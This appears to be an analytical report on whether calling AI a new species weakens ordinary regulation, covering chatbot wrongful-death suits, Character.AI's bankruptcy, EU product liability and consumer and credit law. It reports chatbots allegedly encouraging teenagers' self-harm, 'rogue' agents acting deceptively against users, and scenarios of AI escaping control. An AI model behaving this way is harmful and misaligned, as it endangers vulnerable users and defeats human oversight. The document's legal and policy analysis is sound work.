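# Does Calling AI a New Species Crowd Out Ordinary Regulation?

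## The claim that species talk displaces ordinary rules

Species framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) as a new kind of being, such as an alien mind or a species, rather than as a tool or product. Executives at AI companies and popular historians use it. Critics argue that it draws the attention of lawmakers and the public toward speculative dangers, above all human extinction, and away from existing laws on defective goods, dishonest selling and risky fields such as medicine. Defenders answer that advanced AI may cause harms those laws cannot address, and that people will not build stronger oversight for something they regard as an appliance.

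The disagreement is only about whether talking about AI as a creature leaves society with weaker rules for chatbots, credit scoring and self-driving cars. Someone could believe both that AI might one day wipe out humanity and that it does serious damage now, and still ask this question.

### Who describes AI as a new kind of being

*AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons for AI that have appeared in expert, policy and public debate, including a software service, a black box, an organism and an alien, and discusses what they imply for regulation. Some of these, such as the alien, frame AI as a species, while others, such as the software service, do not.

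Mustafa Suleyman (2024), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, described AI as "something like a new digital species" in a TED talk that went online on 22 April 2024, but told the audience not to take this too literally. He said he had called these systems "just tools" for years, but that mere tools are entirely under human control and AI is less predictable. He offered the metaphor as a way to improve safety by getting people to think about which boundaries to impose. Microsoft AI's page for the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, promotes the phrase as "an unignorable metaphor".

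In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that the letters AI should stand for "alien intelligence", because AI processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. A printing press leaves its owner to choose what to print, but an AI can make that choice itself, so Harari considers it an agent and not a tool. Harari (2025) repeated the point to an audience in Beijing that March, in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*.

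Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a later and more vivid example in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech to a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and compared people who insist that it is only a machine to a child who wants the shapes in a dark bedroom to be a pile of clothes.

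The best-known rejection of this way of talking is *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They object that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". Their own position, the normal technology view, is that AI is transformative but controllable, like electricity or the internet. Some readers misunderstood the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had not meant mundane or predictable. They were criticizing the "exceptionalism" of people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

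### Ordinary regulation and frontier rules

The laws that critics of species framing want to protect are of three kinds, and the phrase "ordinary regulation" covers all of them.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for the harm that defective products cause, mostly through lawsuits after the harm has happened. If a company released a companion chatbot without safeguards for children and a child was harmed, the parents could sue, arguing that the design was defective, provided the court accepted that a chatbot is a product.

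Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Agencies, attorneys general and sometimes private plaintiffs enforce it. A firm that sells a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer without ever checking the quality of the chatbot's legal advice would be a natural target.

Sectoral rules apply to one field of use, such as medical devices, credit, hiring or driving, and many take effect before a product reaches the public. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, supervises medical devices, including some that rely on AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites this supervision and the European Union AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems as reasons why AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

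Frontier rules, by contrast, target the most capable AI models and the risk of catastrophe, whatever people use the models for. An early example is a California bill on the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that he vetoed it partly because it could burden the state's AI companies and because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

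Newsom's second objection reflects the practical difference between sectoral rules, which depend on how a system is used, and frontier rules, which depend on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Part of the problem was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A frontier rule would not have covered the tool, which was not a frontier model, so if ordinary regulation did not catch a failure like this, no other AI law was likely to catch it.

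### Species framing, extinction and humanlike wording

Much of the writing on this subject conflates species framing with existential-risk narratives and humanlike wording. Existential-risk narratives are accounts in which AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Humanlike wording means everyday phrases such as "the AI decided" or "the model thinks".

Calling AI a species doesn't require predicting human extinction, though the two ideas are easy to merge. Fortune (2023) reported that Harari, speaking at a London festival in September 2023, saw AI as an "alien species" that could trigger humanity's extinction. Suleyman's talk also described AI as a species, but it predicted digital companions and partners rather than extinction. When his interviewer suggested that a species able to copy itself in nanoseconds might cause a disaster within an hour, Suleyman replied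 that there was no evidence for this, and that such a capability would appear only if engineers deliberately designed it. He conceded that inviting this thought was a weakness of "the species framing".

The reverse combination also exists. Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways writers think AI could lead to extinction. In the more prominent one, a system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and escapes control. The other involves accident or misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. It doesn't require an alien mind, because AI remains a tool and the danger comes from the person using it. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

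Humanlike wording is distinct from species framing, and the two can conflict. Calling a system alien warns people against imagining it as a person, while humanlike wording encourages them to. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports interviews with AI professionals conducted in 2021 and 2023. Some regarded advanced AI as fundamentally nonhuman and therefore avoided humanlike terms, even when discussing superintelligence. One of them, a researcher at a leading laboratory, said that you cannot put yourself in the shoes of something that has no subjectivity. People also use humanlike wording for products that nobody considers a new form of life, such as when they say a phone "wants" to update.

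Most experiments on how people react to descriptions of AI test existential-risk narratives or humanlike wording rather than species framing. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, with 815 participants in the final sample. Four groups read about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems, in humanlike or plainer wording. One humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; its plainer counterpart said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to people's views, while the warnings left readers gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. No two groups differed only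 in whether AI was described as a new kind of being or as a product, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of species framing.

Such results therefore bear on species framing only indirectly, and how far they apply depends on the case. An experiment with an extinction text is informative if audiences hear "alien species" as a threat, which they may well do after hearing Harari but may not after hearing Suleyman. An experiment with humanlike wording is most useful for worries about blame, since "the AI decided" and "AI is an agent" both present the machine as an actor. The descriptive work doesn't provide the missing evidence either. Anthis and colleagues analysed several hundred thousand newspaper articles and over a million social media posts, but they state that they did not measure the effects of frames.

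### What would count as crowding out

Species framing crowds out ordinary regulation if it results in less of that regulation than there would otherwise have been. This is a causal claim, so testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the framing. A noisy public debate about extinction does not establish crowding out, and neither does a weak consumer law, which may be weak because of lobbying, cost or legislative gridlock. A legislature that passes a dozen bills on deepfakes during an extinction panic has not disproved it either, because it might have passed twenty without the panic.

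Swoboda and colleagues offer a usable procedure, although they apply it to existential-risk narratives and not to species framing. For each effect that critics allege, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms. One alleged effect is that such talk inflates investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think the simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rush of money and new systems then made people more worried about extinction. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not a neutral source. The procedure is still sound, and the problem of a shared cause applies to regulation as much as to investment. A new technology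 that arrives suddenly will prompt both species metaphors and consumer-protection bills, so counting both cannot show whether one held back the other.

Nobody can rerun the past few years without the metaphors, so researchers need other ways to make the comparison. They can randomly assign people to read different texts, look at who pays when an AI system causes harm, or search legislative records for a rule that lawmakers dropped, delayed or traded away, and for the reasons they gave. "Less regulation" should also include narrower court rulings and weaker enforcement, which can happen when an agency moves its staff to other work while the statute remains in force.

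### Four routes by which it could happen

Critics have among them at least four mechanisms in mind by which species talk could displace ordinary rules, and any one could operate even if the others do not.

One way species talk could displace ordinary rules is by diverting public attention. Voters can follow only so many issues, and legislatures have limited time. In a 2023 essay for Noema, the computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors warned that a focus on extinction could distract regulators and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and other more pressing risks. Species talk would have this effect only if people who heard about a dangerous machine species cared less about such problems, or pressed less hard for rules on them.

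Species talk could also shift blame, because an AI described as an agent can be held at fault. Harari speaks of AIs in banks deciding who gets a loan and AIs in companies deciding who gets a job. Credit and hiring law already covers these decisions, and a bank or an employer would normally answer for them. The fear is of blame leakage, where people first blame the AI system and the blame then falls on the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the system. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) replied to Harari directly. She argued that framing shapes policy, and that when people transfer agency to machines they really hand it to whoever designs and controls them.

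Measures designed to contain a superintelligence could also harm ordinary regulation directly, regardless of how the public feels. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such drastic interventions would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology.

The last way species talk could displace ordinary rules is through industry bargaining. Companies might welcome a debate about distant catastrophe, accept some light duties or promise to regulate themselves, and gain relief from liability or sectoral rules in exchange. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has voiced a related suspicion that the people who warn of an existential threat are often those who invest heavily in AI companies. Companies disagree about this, though. Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at Meta, also complained about futuristic speculation and said that current problems deserved full attention.

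The defenders also differ in what they defend. Swoboda and colleagues defend talk of existential risk, and say it can also strengthen the case for regulating present harms. Suleyman and Clark defend the metaphor itself, because they think people who see AI only as a tool will not ask for enough control over it. Neither treats the metaphor as a reason to ignore everyday harms. In the speech that called AI a creature, Clark urged the public to force companies like his own to share economic data and to monitor their platforms for risks to mental health and child safety.

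## How product liability, consumer law and sectoral rules apply to AI

American product liability law developed around cars, drugs and power tools, but bereaved families have used it to sue when they blame a chatbot for a death. Two of their lawsuits show how the law applies to AI and where it remains unsettled.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to personas often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. Garcia alleged that a persona based on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged her son to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died that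 April, aged 16. He had begun using ChatGPT as a study aid seven months before his death, according to a case summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, and his parents allege that it encouraged him to harm himself.

Both families claimed negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless, and strict liability, which applies however careful the manufacturer was. Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to show that the thing is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. To collect damages, the plaintiff also needs a defendant who can pay.

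### Is a chatbot a product?

US courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods but not to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not strictly liable to two people who fell gravely ill after relying on it. The court reasoned that the information in the book, unlike the book itself, was not a product. A chatbot company can similarly argue that it supplies a service rather than an object, and that any harm comes from words.

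Judge Anne Conway rejected the broad version of this argument in Garcia's case on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. So a complaint about missing age checks could go ahead as a product claim, while a complaint that a character voiced a harmful idea might not. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. OpenClassActions, in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, describes that ruling as a signal that developers may not escape product liability by calling their models' words protected expression.

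Some coverage overstated the ruling. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* presents the litigation as having "established" that chatbot apps can be products. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and asked only whether they would give Garcia a legal claim. Her decision does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before any appeals court could review it. It is still the most useful precedent for later plaintiffs because it shows them how to draft a complaint that challenges the app's design and uses the conversation as evidence of what the design did.

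### Was the design or the warning defective?

California, where the Raines sued, lets plaintiffs prove a design defect in either of two ways. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which the Raines argue is true of ChatGPT, according to a law journal post, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Under this second test, it matters a great deal whether the company could easily have used a safer alternative. The Raines say OpenAI could have, alleging that it already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died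 by Suicide* (2025).

Garcia's theory of the defect bears more directly on how people describe AI. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said that the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human, to gain trust" and to keep children engaged by taking the place of real relationships. She treated the product's humanlike character as an engineering decision that the company could have made differently. On this view, the impression that there is somebody in the machine is one of the alleged defects, along with the weak age checks.

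A warning claim is simpler. Manufacturers must warn about dangers that they know or should know about and that users would not recognise for themselves. A parent who sees a homework aid or an entertainment app may well not suspect that a child could come to confide in it for hours a day. Character.AI has since added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. Many US courts do not allow such changes as proof of a defect, to avoid discouraging repairs, but California allows this evidence in strict liability cases.

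### Did the defect cause the death?

Causation is probably the hardest thing for the families to prove. Judges have long tended to treat suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death, though they make exceptions, for example where the defendant could have foreseen it. Teenagers in crisis often have other troubles, and a defendant will point to them.

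OpenAI pleaded misuse in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" in comments carried by ThePrint, and said that the company was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam, whom it accused of breaking its terms of use. This defence tries to shift blame to the victim, and any manufacturer can raise it without calling its product an agent or a creature. The defence that the AI acted on its own would depend on such a description, and California has barred it by statute since January 2026.

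Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have an unusual advantage because the product keeps a transcript. In most disputes over a defective drug or machine, experts have to reconstruct what happened, whereas here a jury could read months of messages in order. The transcript may also support the defence, for example if the chatbot urged the user to seek help.

### Who has paid so far

Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and included no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Five cases were settled in all, according to a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

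Google was a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI. It had paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also brought the start-up's founders back to Google, eWEEK reported, and the families argued that Google had substantially helped develop the technology. Lawyers often look for a second, richer defendant.

The Raines' case has moved more slowly. In February 2026 the San Francisco court put twelve cases against OpenAI under common management, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them. Coordination saves a dozen judges from deciding the same preliminary questions separately, but the Raines have to wait for the group. The proceeding was still open in October 2026 and about to take in more cases. In federal court,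 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

So the families have won the right to proceed, and some have won settlements. They have not yet won an appeals court ruling that a chatbot is a product, which would change the law most.

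### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In a court filing, the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI litigation, reported in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, spoke of "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

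The accounts suggest that Character.AI's losses on its product, rather than lawsuits, brought the company down, though legal costs made things worse. Bot Mutiny, relaying figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's declaration, puts spending on computing at $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Revenue from all sources had peaked at $5.3 million a month, so the company spent more on computing than it had earned in its best month, before paying employees or lawyers.

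Whatever its cause, the bankruptcy has serious consequences for people with claims against the company. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the debtor. Families who have not settled become creditors, and their injury claims ordinarily rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. According to the court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it is also selling its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, the buyer does not take on the company's past liabilities, and claimants seek payment from the sale proceeds instead.

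Those proceeds are modest. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million, and Disney as the buyer of a $20 million package that includes a licence to some of its intellectual property. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales therefore leave roughly $45 million to be shared among all the creditors of a company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

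The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price, made the sale conditional on a court order. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the order had to let users' chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent and find that the buyer bore no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. Under such an order, a teenager who was harmed on the app in 2025 and has not yet sued would have no claim against the company that runs it in 2027.

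Garcia and the other families who settled did so nine months before the bankruptcy filing, but the terms are confidential and outsiders cannot tell whether the families had been paid by then. Claimants with open cases can still pursue Google if they named it as a defendant, because the bankruptcy does not by itself release a solvent co-defendant. Those who can sue only Character Technologies may recover little, because the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

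State officials have been more visibly active in the bankruptcy than the families' lawyers. On 14 October a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two of them later objected to the sale, arguing that the buyer should be bound by the privacy promises Character.AI had made to its users. The company now says that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. Bankruptcy's halt on lawsuits restricts states less than private plaintiffs. A state can generally still enforce its consumer or safety laws, although it cannot simply collect a money judgment.

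### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled the question that Conway could answer only provisionally. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it on a device or uses it over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software not supplied in the course of business. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

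Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot in Portugal in 2027 and a teenager who uses it becomes seriously ill. The chatbot counts as a product, so the family can claim for medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as for physical injury or death. They have to show that the chatbot lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court may consider the chatbot's ability to keep learning after release. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against its importer or authorised representative.

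The larger change is in how they prove it. Families rarely have access to test results or design documents, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. It then eases the burden of proof through presumptions, which the company may rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce | The product was defective |
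| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

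The last row matters most for AI. A claimant who cannot explain how a neural network produced a reply may still win by showing that a defect probably existed and probably contributed to the harm. American plaintiffs have broad rights to demand documents from a defendant, but no comparable rule lowers their standard of proof because a product is complicated.

The new directive also limits a defence that manufacturers had under the 1985 law, which let them escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product left their hands. Software companies control their products for years through updates, so the directive keeps them liable for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of a security update needed for safety.

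The directive does not impose liability for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased scoring system would have to rely on a different law. Lawyers will also argue over how the starting date applies to chatbots, because companies revise them constantly and it will be disputed which revisions amount to a new product. Judges in each member state will have to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to be.

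### Consumer protection: claims about what the product can do

Unlike a product liability case, which starts with an injury, a consumer protection case can start with an advertisement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC, by then under new leadership, finalised the order in February 2025. Although the sum is small, the same reasoning applies easily to bigger firms because it relies on an untested advertising claim and requires no theory of what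 AI is.

State attorneys general are now applying similar reasoning to OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 eight of them, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits. Florida had sued in June. The main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states point to the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and to what they say was a broken pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

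This approach avoids the causation problem in the Raines' case. A state that alleges deception generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It has to show that OpenAI told the public something misleading about the product, and the injuries serve as evidence that the statement was untrue. But victims may not be compensated, because penalties in such cases often go to the state and an order to change the advertising awards them no money.

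Some states have made clear that existing consumer law covers AI. Lyons (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, praises a Utah statute under which a company cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that it used AI. He also praises an advisory in which the Massachusetts attorney general explained how existing consumer, discrimination and data security laws apply. Lyons opposes new AI laws. He argues that a job applicant who suffers racial discrimination is in the same position whether the cause was a supervisor, a spreadsheet or an algorithm, and that special rules for the algorithm will discourage firms from using it. So not everyone who wants ordinary regulation of AI wants more of it, and an argument against treating AI as exceptional can also be an argument against passing sectoral rules for AI.

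### Sectoral rules: the case of credit

Lending is a good example of sectoral rules at work, because lenders were using statistical models to score borrowers decades before chatbots. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and it entitles rejected applicants to learn the specific reasons.

When a bank refuses an applicant after a machine-learning model gives her a low score, it ordinarily has 30 days to notify her, and it must either state its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must identify what lowered the score, such as a short credit history or high existing debts. Telling her that she did not reach the minimum score is not enough. If the model is so complex that the bank's own staff cannot identify the reasons, the bank has broken the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the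 federal agency that oversees much consumer lending, said so in a circular in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In September 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

In this example, the bank must explain the refusal to the applicant, whether a person or software made the decision. She does not have to show an injury, prove that the software was defective, or sue its developer. The rule also influences which models lenders choose, since a model that nobody can interpret is a legal risk.

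Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators had applied sector-specific rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. New York City, for example, adopted a requirement for annual bias audits of automated hiring tools in 2021.

Their paper also explains why these rules fit chatbots badly. A predictive system has one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will default, so an auditor can compare its predictions with what happened. The same generative model can screen loan applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and each use raises different concerns under a different body of law. A regulator learns little about any of these uses by testing the model in isolation. The paper recommends regulating uses and effects, and warns that rules aimed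 at technical features such as computing power tend to cover many uses but address each only superficially.

Some uses of AI have no regulator. A bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers must still follow credit laws, but a lonely teenager talking to an invented character is not officially receiving treatment, so health care rules don't clearly apply. This helps explain why lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots rely on product liability and consumer protection law. Plaintiffs also argue that some of these conversations fall within a regulated field. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

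### The trend since 2023

Litigation has grown fastest. Garcia's suit, filed in October 2024, was the first by a family against Character.AI or Google over a teenager's death. By February 2026, the San Francisco court was coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 new complaints against the company on two days in October 2026, eight from states and five from private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group behind several of the private complaints, says that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. More people use chatbots than in 2023, so some of this growth would have happened even if judges had been no more receptive. But judges have let important cases proceed and two large companies have settled, which makes further suits more attractive to bring.

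Legislation is more mixed. The European Commission proposed the new Product Liability Directive in September 2022, before ChatGPT. The EU adopted it in October 2024, after two years of widely publicized warnings about extinction, and its rules are broader than those they replaced. However, a companion proposal on liability for AI failed, and Colorado delayed its law against algorithmic discrimination. The important duties in US credit law are decades old, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group.

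Overall, the rules that apply after harm has occurred have expanded since 2023, mainly through private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the EU. There is less sign of growth in the American rules that apply before harm occurs. A count of lawsuits cannot show how much faster the rules might have grown without the talk of alien minds, but it does rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that ordinary regulation of AI has been shrinking in every area.

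The October suits also cast doubt on the idea that worries about uncontrolled AI crowd out consumer law. Alongside the material on children and suicide, the states complain of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against their users' intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa has brought a separate count over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

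## Whether fear of a machine species lowers concern about present harms

The states suing OpenAI raised both rogue agents and harm to children, but many critics of species framing expect fear of rogue agents to draw attention away from harms like those to children. Researchers have tested this distraction argument on members of the public, but hardly at all on the institutions that write and enforce rules.

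### How critics make the argument

A well-known early version of this argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month AI pause. Its question of whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might replace it combined species framing with an existential-risk narrative. The letter also cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as helping people tell synthetic media from real media. But they said that hype and fearmongering overshadowed these and steered discussion to the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.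 In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the essay on normal technology, took the same side. According to Techdirt, he called long-term concerns valid but said people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms.

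Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since aimed the complaint at regulators. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they wrote that corporate labs publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to AI destroying humanity, and their "p(hope)". Answers for p(doom) ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna contrast this with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to footage of a thief. The Senate anecdote is weaker evidence than it looks, because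 this was the eighth forum in a series and the one Schumer had set aside for catastrophic risk. Earlier forums dealt with work, elections, and privacy and liability.

In autumn 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science writer Philip Ball then revived the argument that such fears distract from AI's present harms. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) names fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violation and deepfakes as dangers that require urgent legislation. He cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. The distraction argument therefore does not depend on a plot by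 the companies. Ball accepts that Coxon is sincere, and in a longer essay that October, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he blamed politicians and the media for letting the AI industry set the terms of debate.

The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch holds a milder version of this view. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

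Fear of extinction can distract from present harms only if attention is limited, which nobody disputes, and the two compete for the same share of it. In their Noema essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors come closest to explaining why the two would compete. People take cues from one another about where to direct their attention, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing. But worry about extinction could instead take attention away from immigration or sport. It could also bring AI attention that it would not otherwise get, which might increase concern about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that the distraction argument assumes a zero-sum relationship, and they doubt that this generally holds.

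### Three experiments on extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

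Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with the opening text of each story, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read five about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

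The warnings did make catastrophe seem more plausible. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If distraction was also at work, the same readers should have given lower ratings to immediate harms than the control group did. These are the effects on those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
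|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

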